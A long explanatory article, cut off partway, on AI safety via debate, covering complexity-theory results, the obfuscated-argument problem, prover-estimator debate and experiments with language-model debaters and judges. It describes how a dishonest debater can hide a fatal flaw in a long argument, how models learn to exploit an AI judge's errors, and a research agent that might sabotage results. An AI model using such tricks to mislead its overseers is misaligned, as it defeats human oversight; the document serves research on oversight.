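# Whether debate experiments with language models bear out the theory that honesty wins

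## The debate game and the claim that honesty wins it

AI safety via debate is a proposed way of training AI systems on questions whose answers people cannot check themselves. Two AI systems argue about an answer, and a judge (a person or a weaker AI model) reads the argument and decides which of them earns the reward. The proposal comes from Irving, Christiano and Amodei's *AI safety via debate* (2018), written at OpenAI. It rests on the hope that the surest way to win such an argument is to be right and to show it, even when both debaters know far more than the judge. Theorists have proved versions of this claim for idealised players. Experimenters have had language models (the systems behind chatbots) debate each other and counted how often the judge reaches the right answer.

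### Why ordinary supervision runs out

A person can teach an AI system some tasks by showing it what to do. When people can't perform a task but can recognise a good performance, they can rate the system's attempts instead, and training pushes it toward whatever they rate highly. Irving and colleagues give the example of a robot doing a backflip. Developers also fine-tune language models this way, using the method called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

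An AI system is hard to supervise when a person can neither do the task nor tell whether the system has done it. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) gives some fairly ordinary examples: confirming the solution to a graduate-level physics problem takes expertise, evaluating a literature review takes a lot of time, and spotting a race condition in code (a bug that depends on the order in which operations run) takes careful reasoning.

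People can still rate outputs in such cases, but their ratings are no longer a reliable guide to the truth. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues point out in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) that if raters cannot distinguish true outputs from false ones, human feedback trains a model merely to sound truthful. Replacing the human rater with an AI judge doesn't fix this. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) describe how a model learns during training to exploit its AI judge's systematic errors, a problem that gets worse when the judge is weaker than the model. Scalable oversight is the search for supervision methods that keep working as a system becomes more capable than its supervisor, and debate is one candidate.

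### The rules

In the simplest version of the game, two agents see a question and each states an answer, and their answers may agree. They then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit, and a judge decides which agent gave the most true, useful information. One agent's gain is the other's loss, so neither benefits from going easy on its opponent. After training, the agent can answer without a debate.

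The theory that honesty wins depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They say that whether this holds in a particular setting is an empirical question. If it holds, they hope that at every Nash equilibrium of the game (a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by switching alone) both agents try to tell the truth as convincingly as they can.

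Irving and colleagues give the informal example of a debate about where to go on vacation. Alice says Alaska. Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer, so the judge leans toward Bob. Alice replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. They continue until one of them has nothing left to say that would change the judge's mind. The debate follows a single line of dispute rather than covering every merit of both places, and an agent that abandons that line, say by switching to Hawaii halfway through, loses. Irving and colleagues compare debate to the board game Go, where a novice cannot evaluate a master's move but can see who won after two masters have played the game out.

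### A disputed sum

The vacation example shows what a debate looks like, and an arithmetic example shows why debate might work. Suppose the question is the sum of 14, 3, 27, 8, 19, 6, 11 and 32, and the judge can add only two numbers. The total is 120, but Alice claims it is 130.

The rules require Alice to back up any total by stating the totals of its two halves. Bob then picks the half he wants to dispute, and Alice has to split that one too. Here she says the first four numbers add up to 52 and the last four to 78. The judge adds 52 and 78, gets 130, and finds nothing wrong. Bob disputes the 78. Alice says it consists of 25 (from 19 and 6) and 53 (from 11 and 32), and the judge confirms that 25 and 53 make 78. Bob disputes the 53. Only two numbers remain, so the judge adds 11 and 32, gets 43, and Alice loses.

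| Numbers | True total | Alice's claim |
|---|---|---|
| all eight | 120 | 130 |
| 14, 3, 27, 8 | 52 | 52 |
| 19, 6, 11, 32 | 68 | 78 |
| 19, 6 | 25 | 25 |
| 11, 32 | 43 | 53 |

Alice could not have escaped by splitting the total differently. If the two halves she states add up to a false total, at least one of them is false, because two true halves would add up to the true total. Bob can therefore always attack a false half, and if Alice spreads the error over both, he can attack either one. If her halves don't add up to her total, the judge catches the mismatch immediately. Alice does best to open with the true total. Had she said 120 at the start, every half she stated could have been true, and Bob would have had nothing to attack.

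The method also scales very well. With 1,048,576 (2²⁰) numbers, Alice and Bob need nineteen splits to get down to a pair, and the judge does twenty additions instead of more than a million. Irving and colleagues use prime numbers as their example. Alice states how many primes there are below some huge number, Bob disputes the count for one half of the range, and they keep halving the disputed range until the judge only has to test whether a single number is prime. A similar game exists outside AI. *Permissionless Refereed Tournaments* (2022) describes two parties in a dispute over a long computation. A referee guides them through a binary search to the one step on which they disagree, then carries out that step. The formal results on debate extend the same method from sums to a very broad class of problems.

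The argument depends on a good opponent, though, because Bob has to know which half is false. Suppose he can't do the sums either and guesses, while Alice puts the whole error into one half each time. With eight numbers, he catches her one time in four. With a million, he catches her about once in 524,000 debates, and the rest of the time the judge checks a correct addition and rewards Alice for lying. The judge also has to get the last step right. A judge who thinks that 11 and 32 make 53 will side with Alice no matter how well Bob plays. Finally, the question has to split into parts the way a sum does. Irving and colleagues acknowledge that the procedure works perfectly when considerations combine by something as simple as addition, but that it is unclear whether it gives the right outcome in general.

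### The first experiment

Language models in 2018 were too weak to argue, so the first test used images of handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection. The judge was a classifier that Irving and colleagues trained to name the digit in an image after seeing only a few of its non-black pixels. It was right 59.4% of the time with six pixels picked at random and 48.2% of the time with four.

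Two players saw the whole image, and one argued for the true digit while the other argued for a false one. Both declared their digits in advance, then took turns revealing one pixel at a time. The judge chose whichever of the two digits better fit the revealed pixels. The honest player won 88.9% of the time with six pixels and 85.2% with four. The test was hard on the honest player because the liar could try all nine false digits on each image and won if any of them worked.

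Declaring the digit in advance helped the honest player a lot. When the liar could win with any wrong guess by the judge, and so could change the story along the way, the honest player's share of wins fell to 74.4% with six pixels and 59.7% with four. OpenAI's announcement, *AI safety via debate* (2018), suggests that honesty had an edge because an image probably contains more pixels that convincingly show the truth than pixels that convincingly show a lie.

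Still, the experiment is a toy version of debate. Players can choose pixels misleadingly but cannot fake them, whereas debaters using words can make things up. The players' advantage was seeing more of the picture, which stands in for the case people worry about, where the AI reasons better than the judge. The players also chose their pixels by brute search rather than by anything they had learned, trying 10,000 continuations per move and using the judge itself to evaluate how each would end. The experiment therefore did not test whether training would ever produce play that good.

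The experiment does show roughly how well honesty fares when play is close to the best possible and the judge is unreliable. The liar still won on about one image in nine, mostly by passing off other digits as eights and nines. Irving and colleagues suspect that the rules caused this, since a player could reveal only non-black pixels and so could not prove that a stroke was missing.

Other researchers saw the gap between this and real arguments right away. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) calls for evidence on whether the central claim holds for statements that aren't easy to fact-check, and on whether people can judge accurately when the debaters are more skilled than the judges at persuasion and deception.

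### Debates in words

To answer such questions, experimenters need a task where they know the right answer, the debaters know it too (or could), and the judge doesn't. Most of the early studies used a reading test called *QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021). It has 6,737 multiple-choice questions about English texts that average some 5,000 tokens (the words and word pieces in which language models process text). About half the questions belong to a hard subset, which most people got wrong when they had 45 seconds with the text, although careful readers agreed on the answers. The test was made to measure whether models could understand long documents, but it also suited debate researchers because they could hide the document from the judge.

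In this literature, hidden information means that the debaters can read a story that the judge cannot. Michael and colleagues used science fiction stories so that judges could almost never know the answer from elsewhere. They also reduced the four answer options to the right one and the most tempting wrong one. Before the arguments began, judges gave each answer a probability between 45% and 55% in 91% of the debates. The debaters may quote short passages, and software marks the quotations that appear in the text.

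Arnesen and colleagues print a typical exchange, in which the judge has to decide from brief quotations whether a family is travelling together through space for missionary work or for money. One debater quotes a family member's plans for a growing community, and the other quotes the grandfather complaining about relatives who are after his fortune.

In most of these studies the experimenters also tell each debater which answer to defend, so one debater has to argue for something false. The 2018 proposal has no such rule, and Irving and colleagues count it as a strength that nobody in their game is forced to lie. They still assigned sides in their own image experiment, reasoning that if an honest player beats any liar, a player trained to win would become honest. Some later designs again let debaters choose what to defend. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako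 and Goyal, 2026), a proposer gives its own answer and a critic decides whether to agree with it.

Experiments usually compare debate with consultancy, which Michael and colleagues introduced as a worst case of training on human feedback. In consultancy, a single AI or person argues for one answer, which is wrong half the time, and the judge hears no opponent. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in much the same position as this judge. But an ordinary chatbot isn't told to defend a wrong answer half the time, and Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) concede in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* that this difference probably makes consultancy a weak baseline. They also tested an open form, in which the consultant chooses the answer, to see how often a model that chooses a wrong answer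 can convince a weaker judge of it.

Nearly all of this work uses two easily confused measurements, judge accuracy and debater strength. Judge accuracy is the share of verdicts that match the known correct answer. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) compute it from debates between two copies of the same model, so that neither side has the more skilful advocate. Debater strength is how good a model is at winning against other models. To measure it, Khan and colleagues have each pair of models argue both sides of a question and convert the results into Elo ratings, the system used in chess, in which a 400-point lead means winning about ten times in eleven. Ratings can be calculated without knowing the right answers, so a model could in principle raise its rating by getting better at defending either side, true or false,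 without making the judge more accurate.

### Prompting and training

The easiest way to run a debate is to take a trained language model and prompt it with written instructions to argue for an answer. The model doesn't learn from the verdict. Researchers can make a prompted debater stronger by best-of-N sampling, in which the model writes N arguments and a second model keeps the one it rates most persuasive. Khan and colleagues used values of N up to sixteen. Radhakrishnan's *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* treats this method as an approximation of training, since it favours the arguments that a trained debater would learn to produce. However, it can only select from arguments the model could already produce.

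Training uses the judge's verdict to adjust the model. In self-play, one model argues both sides, or plays both proposer and critic, and learns from the results. In the 2026 experiments by Kenton and colleagues, the judge votes eight separate times on each debate. If six votes favour the proposer, the proposer's turn earns 0.75 and the critic's turn earns 0.25, and both results adjust the same model. The judge normally stays fixed during training. Irving and colleagues warned that training the judge alongside the debaters would make a particularly bad test, because it assumes access to the truth, which debate is supposed to do without.

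The theory describes the end point of such training. Kenton and colleagues wrote in 2024 that it guarantees accurate supervision only when the debaters have converged in training on the judge's signal, and that their own prompted debates were a proxy for that. Nothing ensures that training gets there. OpenAI pointed out in 2018 that self-play had worked well for Go and other games, but without any theoretical guarantee. The theorems assume players who never miss the false half of the sum, while the experiments use language models that sometimes miss it and judges who sometimes add wrongly, so it is an open question how much the experimental scores can show about the theorems.

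## What the theorems assume and what they promise

The theorems about debate come from computational complexity theory, which sorts problems by how much time or memory a computer needs to solve them. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size, such as its square or cube. Theorists use polynomial time as a rough standard for what is feasible. An algorithm whose running time doubles with every extra digit of input soon becomes impractical, even on fairly small problems.

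### Why more rounds help

Irving and colleagues model debate mathematically by replacing the human judge with a polynomial-time algorithm that answers yes or no and giving the debaters unlimited computing power. A judge working alone can answer only the questions in the class P, those a polynomial-time algorithm can solve. If an AI system may show the judge a solution, the judge can settle any question in the class NP, but no others. Every yes answer to an NP question has a proof that takes polynomial time to check. For instance, a huge sudoku is hard to fill in, but a completed grid is easy to check.

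Adding an opponent widens the range of questions a judge can decide. Suppose Alice makes one statement, Bob makes one reply, and then the judge decides. Alice wins only if she can find a statement that survives every reply Bob could make. The judge can't check every reply but doesn't need to, because Bob will find a damaging one if it exists. Each further round adds another layer of statement and reply.

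| Statements in the debate | What the verdict settles if both sides play perfectly | Class |
|---|---|---|
| none | what the judge can work out alone | P |
| one | whether Alice has a proof that passes the judge's check | NP |
| two | whether Alice has a statement that survives every reply | Σ₂P |
| a number that grows polynomially with the question | whether Alice can win a long exchange of statements and replies | PSPACE |

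PSPACE contains every question that a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it runs. According to the theorem, every such question has a polynomial-time judge for whom optimal play in a debate with polynomially many statements gives the right answer. Most theorists believe that PSPACE is far larger than NP, although nobody has proved it.

The judge is equally limited in all these cases, so the extra power comes from the rounds. If Alice and Bob disagree about a computer simulation with 2¹⁰⁰ (more than 10³⁰) steps, they can halve the disputed stretch as they did with the sum. After a hundred halvings they disagree about a single step, which the judge can run. Ten halvings would leave 2⁹⁰ steps in dispute. Irving and colleagues note that this works only for deterministic simulations. They also treat the comparison with complexity classes as an analogy, and don't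 expect any trainable system to solve every problem in PSPACE.

The theorem concerns which answer wins and implies very little about what the debaters say along the way. When the true answer is yes, Alice has a winning reply to anything Bob says, so Bob does no worse by lying. The theorem therefore doesn't support the hope that both agents will tell the truth at equilibrium.

The judge needs two AI systems because the method that would let it check a single system doesn't carry over to human judgement. Theorists have known since the early 1990s that a single untrusted prover can convince a polynomial-time verifier of any true statement in PSPACE, provided the verifier can ask random questions. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) explains that this method requires a full mathematical description of the computation, which nobody has for human judgement. Debate theorists therefore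 model human judgement as an oracle, a black box that takes a question and returns an answer. With an oracle, the PSPACE result still holds for two debaters but not for one prover.

Chen and colleagues object that debate needs two AI systems with the right incentives and equal ability, one of them truthful. The PSPACE theorem doesn't require a truthful debater, since Alice and Bob only have to play to win. Equal ability is a more serious worry, because in the arithmetic example a Bob who can't do the sums almost never catches Alice.

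### How much the judge has to read

When the debaters have unlimited computing power, the judge can also skip nearly all of the transcript. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) defines a question's Debate Query Complexity as the fewest bits (zeros and ones) of the input and transcript that a judge can read and still decide correctly.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that debates can settle every problem in PSPACE (and a slightly larger class, PSPACE/poly) while the judge reads only a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the input's size. Their main trick is to have Alice write down every intermediate result of the judge's own checking procedure and Bob point to one that doesn't follow from its two inputs. The judge reads Bob's pointer, the disputed result and its two inputs. A pointer into a list of m results takes log₂ m bits, so the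 judge reads log₂ m + 3 bits in all.

For an input of a million bits, the paper puts the judge's work at around 20 queries, however complex the problem. That is a little optimistic, because the number depends on the length of the checking procedure. For a procedure with a trillion steps, the formula gives 43 queries, which is still very few bits for the judge to read.

Counting bits is a poor way to measure human effort, because a person also has to understand what the bits refer to. The proof assumes the debaters have a complete description of the judge's procedure, which nobody has for a human or a large language model. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether debates between real language models need as few queries as their theory predicts.

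### Obfuscated arguments

The most important objection to the early theory came from watching people debate. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, reports that a team at OpenAI spent the second half of 2019 looking for rules that would let non-experts get correct answers from experts. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano described a problem they couldn't fix.

The debaters argued over physics questions, including ones about icebergs, a train on a circular track and a ball on a string. The team wanted judges who could reason but didn't know the physics, so they accepted people who answered all five questions on a critical-reasoning test correctly and got at least one easy physics problem wrong.

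At first, dishonest debaters succeeded through evasion and ambiguity. They could make a vague statement early on and decide later what it had meant. The team responded by adding cross-examination, which lets the opponent question a copy of the debater saved when the statement was made. The copy doesn't know how the debate went afterwards. Human debaters can't be copied, so a teammate who had seen the debate only up to that point answered instead.

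These rules didn't stop a dishonest debater who built a long argument with a fatal error somewhere in it. Both debaters knew that the conclusion was false, but neither could find the bad step. Barnes and Christiano call this an obfuscated argument, and they show how to build one in formal logic. To defend a false claim F, the debater picks a statement A that has an even chance of being true, then asserts both "A" and "if A, then F". Together these imply F, and exactly one of them is false. (If A is true, the second is false, and if A is false, the first is false and logicians count the second as true.) The debater can split each assertion again with a fresh statement, and after ten rounds there are 1,024 assertions, exactly one of them false, and even the debater who built the argument doesn't know which.

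The halving method that worked for sums can break down in the same way. Suppose the question is whether some number with hundreds of digits is prime. Both debaters can tell from a fast test that it isn't. Alice nevertheless claims that it has no factor below some cut-off and none above it. Bob knows that at least one of these claims is false, but he can't tell which without learning something about the factors, and nobody knows an efficient way to find them. Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would fool anyone for long, because a judge could learn to distrust arguments of that form. They worried more about the physics arguments, because those looked like ordinary honest ones.

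The judge struggles to tell an honest critic from a dishonest one because both make the same objection. An honest critic facing an obfuscated argument can say only that it has many steps and that each has a small chance of being wrong. A dishonest critic can say this about a long argument that is sound. In either case, any step the judge checks will almost certainly be fine. Honest arguments do get long. Barnes and Christiano show two that already have around thirty claims each with less than half of the argument written out.

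The evidence consists of worked examples, with no figures for how often judges went wrong. Barnes and Christiano write that, as far as they could tell, such an argument was possible for every physics question they had studied, but according to a reply below their post, nobody had systematically asked other experts to look for the flaws. Irving and others had raised the worry in theory years before. The human debates added the finding that people can often construct these arguments in ordinary language.

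This is the one case in which an experiment changed the theory. Theorists had hoped that two debaters could guide a judge through an argument far too large for anyone to write out. Barnes and Christiano came to think that when debaters have limited ability, we can trust roughly only the conclusions that they have the computing power to verify themselves. If the debaters run in polynomial time, that means the class MA, which is like NP except that the checker may use random numbers. The protocols theorists have designed since are largely attempts to get around this problem.

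### Writing the whole argument out

The simplest repair is to have Alice write out her entire argument, down to steps that the judge can check. In the addition example, she would state every subtotal at once. If the total is wrong, at least one of the additions must be wrong. Bob can find it by checking each one, then point it out to the judge, who checks only that addition.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras turned this idea into a protocol with a proof in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*. "Doubly efficient" means that the honest debater and the judge both need only a feasible amount of computation. The honest side wins even against a liar with unlimited computing power, because no amount of computation can make a false step true.

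The drawback is that the full argument may be enormous. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) notes that even when an AI system's own reasoning is quite short, the version broken into steps a human can judge can be far too long for the system to produce. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, compare having to produce the full argument to asking a programmer to document every piece of a program so thoroughly that the documentation answers every plausible criticism in advance. This requirement removes much of debate's appeal, which was that the judge and the debaters could ignore most of the argument.

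### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed prover-estimator debate to keep the single line of dispute while taking away the advantage of obfuscation. Alice, the prover, breaks claims into smaller ones. Bob, the estimator, doesn't have to find the false one. He only puts probabilities on them, and Alice has to show that his probabilities are wrong. The debate goes as follows:

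1. Alice answers the question yes or no, and Bob gives a probability that the answer is yes. Alice gets a small starting reward, which is larger on average the more probability Bob gives to her answer.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right, and breaks the question into q smaller claims.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the smaller claims, including how they depend on each other.
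4. Bob's new probabilities imply a probability for the original question. If he first said 90% and the new numbers imply 60%, Alice gains in proportion to the 30-point gap if she called his estimate too high, and loses as much if she called it too low. Whatever she gains, Bob loses.
5. Alice picks one of the smaller claims, Bob's probability for it carries over, and they repeat steps 2 to 4 on that claim.
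6. After d levels, the human judge decides the small claim that remains. Alice gains or loses depending on how far off Bob's last probability was and whether she had the direction right.

Suppose Alice defends a falsehood with ten claims, one of them false, and neither player knows which. Bob gives each claim a 90% chance of being true. Alice will most likely pick a true one, so Bob is off by only 10 percentage points. If she splits that claim in the same way, his error falls to about one point. Her reward depends on his error, so she gets almost nothing. Bob therefore wins when nobody can find the flaw, whereas under the earlier rules Alice did.

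The protocol must also let an honest Alice win, because Bob could express the same doubts about a sound argument. If she knows the right answer to every smaller claim, she can keep choosing the one where Bob's estimate is furthest off. Eventually he must either contradict his earlier numbers or disagree with the human judge. The rewards grow from level to level, so her gain at that point outweighs her earlier losses.

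For this to work, Brown-Cohen and colleagues need the breakdown to meet two conditions, provability and stability. Provability means that Alice has a single strategy that correctly answers the question and every smaller claim in the breakdown, so knowing that the conclusion is true is not enough. Stability limits how much small errors in the smaller claims can affect the conclusion. A breakdown is ρ-stable if, whenever each smaller answer has at most a probability p of being wrong, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρp, however the errors are correlated.

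Both this paper and a follow-up use the example of a claim that holds if most published studies support it. With 99 studies, the numbers work out like this:

| Argument | How many supporting claims must fail to overturn it | ρ |
|---|---|---|
| all 99 claims must hold | 1 of 99 | 99 |
| a majority is enough, and 50 studies support it | 1 of 50 | 50 |
| a majority is enough, and 66 studies support it | 17 of 66 | about 4 |

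If breakdowns are provable and stable on nearly all questions, the main theorem guarantees Alice an honest strategy that earns an average reward of at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on nearly all of them, whatever strategy Bob uses. The theorem also guarantees that, whatever strategy Alice uses, some Bob can hold her average reward to at most 1/ρ^(d+1) times the share of questions she answers correctly, plus a small error. A prover who is right 80% of the time can therefore earn only about 80% of what an honest one earns. This limit holds even when Alice's breakdown is unstable and full of claims that nobody can answer, so unstable breakdowns take away a true argument's chance of winning but don't help false arguments.

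A corollary applies this to training. It uses a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which Alice commits to a strategy and Bob then picks his best reply. Suppose the breakdown is provable with probability at least 1 − ε/ρ^(d+1), and stable with at least the same probability. Suppose also that the players are at an approximate equilibrium, where neither could gain more than α by changing strategy, and that α is below ε/ρ^(d+1). Then Alice answers more than a 1 − 5ε fraction of the questions correctly. In the proof, 2ε of the possible error comes from questions without a suitable breakdown, ε from errors in Bob's estimates, and 2ε from the tolerance α.

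An honest prover's guaranteed reward is only 1/ρ^(d+1), and the tolerance has to be smaller than ε times that reward, which becomes very strict as debates get deeper. The guarantee is about Alice's answers, so Bob's probabilities can be far from what anyone with more knowledge would give, as long as Alice can't exploit them.

There are other reasons for caution. The bound on Bob's computation contains the factor 2^(3q), where q is the number of claims Alice makes at a time, and this factor is about a billion when q is ten. The proof constructs Bob by repeatedly correcting his estimates against the true answers, which only exponential computing power could supply. It therefore shows that a good estimator exists but doesn't give developers a practical way to find one. The theory is also new, and the first preprint, from 2025, had an error in its main theorem because of how it defined stability.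 The July 2026 version corrects the error.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that developers could tell whether training has succeeded from the average reward of Alice, the prover. This works only if Bob, the estimator, plays close to his best reply, since a lying prover can also earn a high reward against a weak estimator.

### Stability as a limit

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) later gave a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. Alice breaks her claim into smaller ones and states which are true. If the breakdown is too sensitive to errors, Bob shows this and Alice loses immediately. Otherwise he picks one of the smaller claims at random, with probabilities that depend on how much the conclusion relies on each, and the debate continues on that claim.

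Bob can catch a lie without knowing which claim is false. Suppose Alice says that 66 of 99 studies support her, when in fact fewer than half do. At least 17 of the 66 must then be false, so if Bob picks one of them at random, it will be false about a quarter of the time. Over five levels with ρ = 4, Bob catches a lie at least once in 1,024 debates on average. By comparison, a five-level breakdown with 99 claims at each split has about 9.5 billion claims at the bottom.

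Li and colleagues also prove a stronger guarantee for this protocol than the one for prover-estimator debate. Theirs holds for every question, and honesty is a dominant strategy, meaning it is the best policy whatever the opponent does. The guarantee for prover-estimator debate is an average over questions, so the remaining errors could all fall on the ones that matter most.

They also prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it uses human judgement only as a black box. So for claims with no stable breakdown, obfuscated arguments remain a problem, and a cleverer set of rules of the same kind won't help. Chen and colleagues run into a similar limit with a single prover. One of their methods lets the verifier spot-check a few answers from the oracle, but only if the conclusion would survive a small fraction of wrong ones. (Another works without this condition, but needs an oracle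 with a special algebraic structure.)

Li and colleagues think the restriction is natural, since we should distrust an argument that relies on many fuzzy human judgements and fails if any one of them is wrong. This seems right for a review of medical studies, but it is less reassuring for a mathematical proof or a computer program, where one bad line can invalidate the whole thing. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that future protocols might use proof-checking software for mathematical claims and debate for fuzzier ones, although some questions won't separate cleanly into the two kinds.

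### The five premises

Brown-Cohen and colleagues see their result as one part of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe to use. The argument depends on four claims: training has made the system good at the debate game, being good at the game implies that it is mostly honest, it will stay about as honest once people use it, and its users can tolerate some errors. The theorems support only the second claim, and only if there is good human input and a way to keep obfuscated arguments from winning. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that the sketch of this safety case still has "a lot more holes to fill".

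The guarantee that honest answers win rests on five premises:

1. Reliable judge: the judge decides the small claims at the end of a debate correctly.
2. Checkable steps: a true answer breaks into steps that the debaters can produce and the judge can check.
3. Stable decomposition: small errors in the steps don't overturn the conclusion.
4. Matching protocol: the debate that experimenters run is the one that theorists analysed, including the number of rounds and who chooses the answer.
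5. Equilibrium reached: training brings the debaters to an approximate equilibrium.

The PSPACE theorem doesn't require stability, because debaters with unlimited computing power can find a lone false step. Doubly-efficient debate doesn't require it either, because Alice writes everything out. Stability is necessary when debaters have limited computing power and explore only part of an argument.

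To test the judge, an experimenter would have to measure accuracy on the final claims by themselves. The share of correct verdicts in whole debates isn't a substitute, since it also reflects how well the debaters argued. Average accuracy on a random set of claims isn't enough either, because the debaters choose which claims the judge sees, and a dishonest one will look for those that the judge gets wrong. The theory doesn't protect against this, because it treats the oracle's answers as the truth, which makes a consistent human error part of the "correct" answer.

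To test whether an argument's steps are checkable, the experimenter would ask the debater about each smaller claim separately, compare its replies with known answers, and measure whether the judge can tell if the smaller claims add up to the larger one. Measuring accuracy on the original question isn't enough because, as Barnes and Christiano point out, experts often have good reason to be 90% sure of something without being able to write down an argument that a layperson could check step by step. Their confidence may come from having seen many similar cases. If language models reach answers in this way, a model could be right and still be able to give the judge only an argument that it can't confirm.

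An experimenter measuring stability has to search for the worst combination of errors in the smaller answers, because the definition of stability covers coordinated errors. Changing some of the answers at random and counting how often the conclusion changes would greatly overstate stability. In the example with 66 supporting studies out of 99, independent errors with a 10% chance each would almost never overturn the majority. An adversary who could coordinate the errors, while keeping each study's chance of error at 10%, could overturn it nearly 40% of the time.

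Reading the rules partly settles whether an experiment's protocol matches a theorem's. The theorems differ on who chooses the answer. In the PSPACE result and the work on Debate Query Complexity, one debater always argues for yes and the other for no, so experiments with assigned sides fit them well enough. In prover-estimator debate and in Li and colleagues' protocol, Alice chooses the answer. An experiment with assigned sides can still show whether the truth is easier to defend, but it leaves out the choice that the prover-estimator guarantee is about. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also concede that prover-estimator debate lacks the argument and counterargument of the 2018 proposal, which is what most people would recognise as a debate. An experiment that departs from the rules analysed in the theorems needs evidence that the departure makes no difference, for example from running the same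 questions with free and assigned answers, or with more and fewer rounds.

The natural test for the equilibrium is to freeze one debater, train a new opponent against it, and measure how much the opponent gains. A gain above the tolerance shows that the players haven't reached the required equilibrium. If the opponent gains nothing, that is weaker evidence that they have, because a better training method might still find a winning strategy. Irving and colleagues warned that agents might learn to be honest, forget how to defend themselves against dishonesty, and then start losing to it again, so an experimenter would have to repeat the test as training continues rather than rely on one good result at the end.

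## Three readings of the experiments

Experimenters have rarely tested the five premises separately. Most have measured how often a judge picks the right answer, and some have also measured how the judge's accuracy changes as the debaters get better at winning. Researchers can accept the same measurements and still disagree about whether they support the theory.

There are roughly three readings of the experiments. On the supportive reading, they are evidence that honesty wins. On the premise-by-premise reading, they mostly test something other than what the theorems prove. On the sceptical reading, they are a reason not to rely on the guarantee. No single author defends any of these readings in full. Each combines arguments from several works, and some researchers' arguments appear in more than one.

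### The supportive reading

The case starts from a prediction by Arnesen and colleagues that if models get better at refuting arguments as fast as they get better at arguing in general, debates between more skilled models should lead to more accurate verdicts. This prediction could easily have failed, because neither team selected or rewarded arguments for making the judge more accurate. Khan and colleagues selected arguments with a model that judged only their persuasiveness and had no access to the story, and Arnesen and colleagues rewarded their debaters for winning. Both teams could have ended up with debaters who defended true and false answers equally well, and with judges who did no better than before.

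In both studies, however, judges became more accurate as the debaters became stronger. Khan and colleagues found that extra skill helped the debater with the right answer more than it helped its opponent. As a hypothetical example, a model whose rating is 100 points higher when it defends the truth would beat a copy of itself defending the falsehood about 64% of the time. With a 200-point gap, it would win about 76% of the time. Khan and colleagues say the pattern in their results suggests that, at least in debates about these stories, telling the truth is easier than lying, a central assumption of the 2018 proposal.

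Optimising models to persuade did not help judges when there was no opponent. Khan and colleagues found that judges became less accurate as consultants became more persuasive, and Arnesen and colleagues found no clear trend. So it seems unlikely that judges improved in debate simply because optimised models write clearer or more informative text.

Arnesen and colleagues also argue that the rise in accuracy suggests the debaters learned something connected to the truth, not just tricks such as repetition and baseless claims. If a trick works just as well for a false answer as for a true one, a debater who learns it will win more often, but the judge won't become more accurate. Consistent with this, the debaters quoted the story more as training went on, while the consultants became more repetitive.

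Julian Michael, who worked on that study and on the earlier one with human debaters, makes the case in a talk from late 2024, *Empirical Progress on Debate*. He describes sandwiching, in which researchers check whether a non-expert can use an AI system to reach an expert's accuracy. If the non-expert can, he argues, that is some evidence that an expert could supervise a system that knows more than any expert in the same way. He thinks the upward trend is evidence that "if we keep optimizing the stronger AI, we'll be in good shape".

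Michael also concedes quite a lot:

- Khan and colleagues' AI judge believed the consultant about 90% of the time, so it was far too easy to fool. (Arnesen and colleagues trained a better-calibrated judge for this reason, and the upward trend for debate held.)
- Google DeepMind's 2024 study found no benefit from debate on closed-book questions, where there is no hidden text and the judge is simply a weaker model.
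- Current models aren't very good at debating or judging. He expects debate to need a lot of human feedback, and about as much investment as developers already put into reinforcement learning from human feedback.
- The experiments made the supervisor more accurate, whereas the goal is to train a model that is itself more truthful.

Press coverage was more enthusiastic. Quanta Magazine's *Debate May Help AI Models Converge on Truth* overstated the 2024 DeepMind study's result by reporting that debate improved accuracy on every task. Kenton and colleagues later described the result as mixed. Kenton also warned in the Quanta article that debate might not beat simple baselines on some tasks, partly because models respond to irrelevant things such as who speaks last.

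The 2026 training study by Kenton and colleagues partly fills the last gap on Michael's list, because it measures whether the trained model itself gets mathematics questions right. They call the outcome "a positive update on the feasibility of debate". In their announcement, they suggest that strong optimisation against any fixed source of reward, however intelligent, will find its flaws unless something in the training prevents this. An opponent who points out the flaws could prevent it.

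These researchers claim less than the strongest supportive reading does. Feasibility means that developers can get debate training to work, a weaker claim than that honesty wins whenever both sides play well. Khan and colleagues call their trend only "weak evidence" about optimal play. Irving told Quanta Magazine that the results were steps in the right direction and that further experiments might strengthen them.

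### The premise-by-premise reading

An experiment can show whether one of a proof's premises holds in practice, but it can't confirm or refute a correct proof. Judge accuracy is a poor guide to whether any single premise holds because it depends on all the premises at once.

In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), Buhl, Pfau, Irving and colleagues consider an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for example by producing false results. They propose training the agent through debate so that it becomes honest. For this to work, no dishonest answer may score higher than an honest one at the debate game's equilibrium. This must also hold for debaters with realistic computing power, so that training can reach that equilibrium.

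Buhl and colleagues describe convergence to equilibrium as a goal of training. Someone who wants to rely on their safety case needs separate evidence that the agent debates well and that good debaters are mostly honest, and a high score for the judge doesn't establish either.

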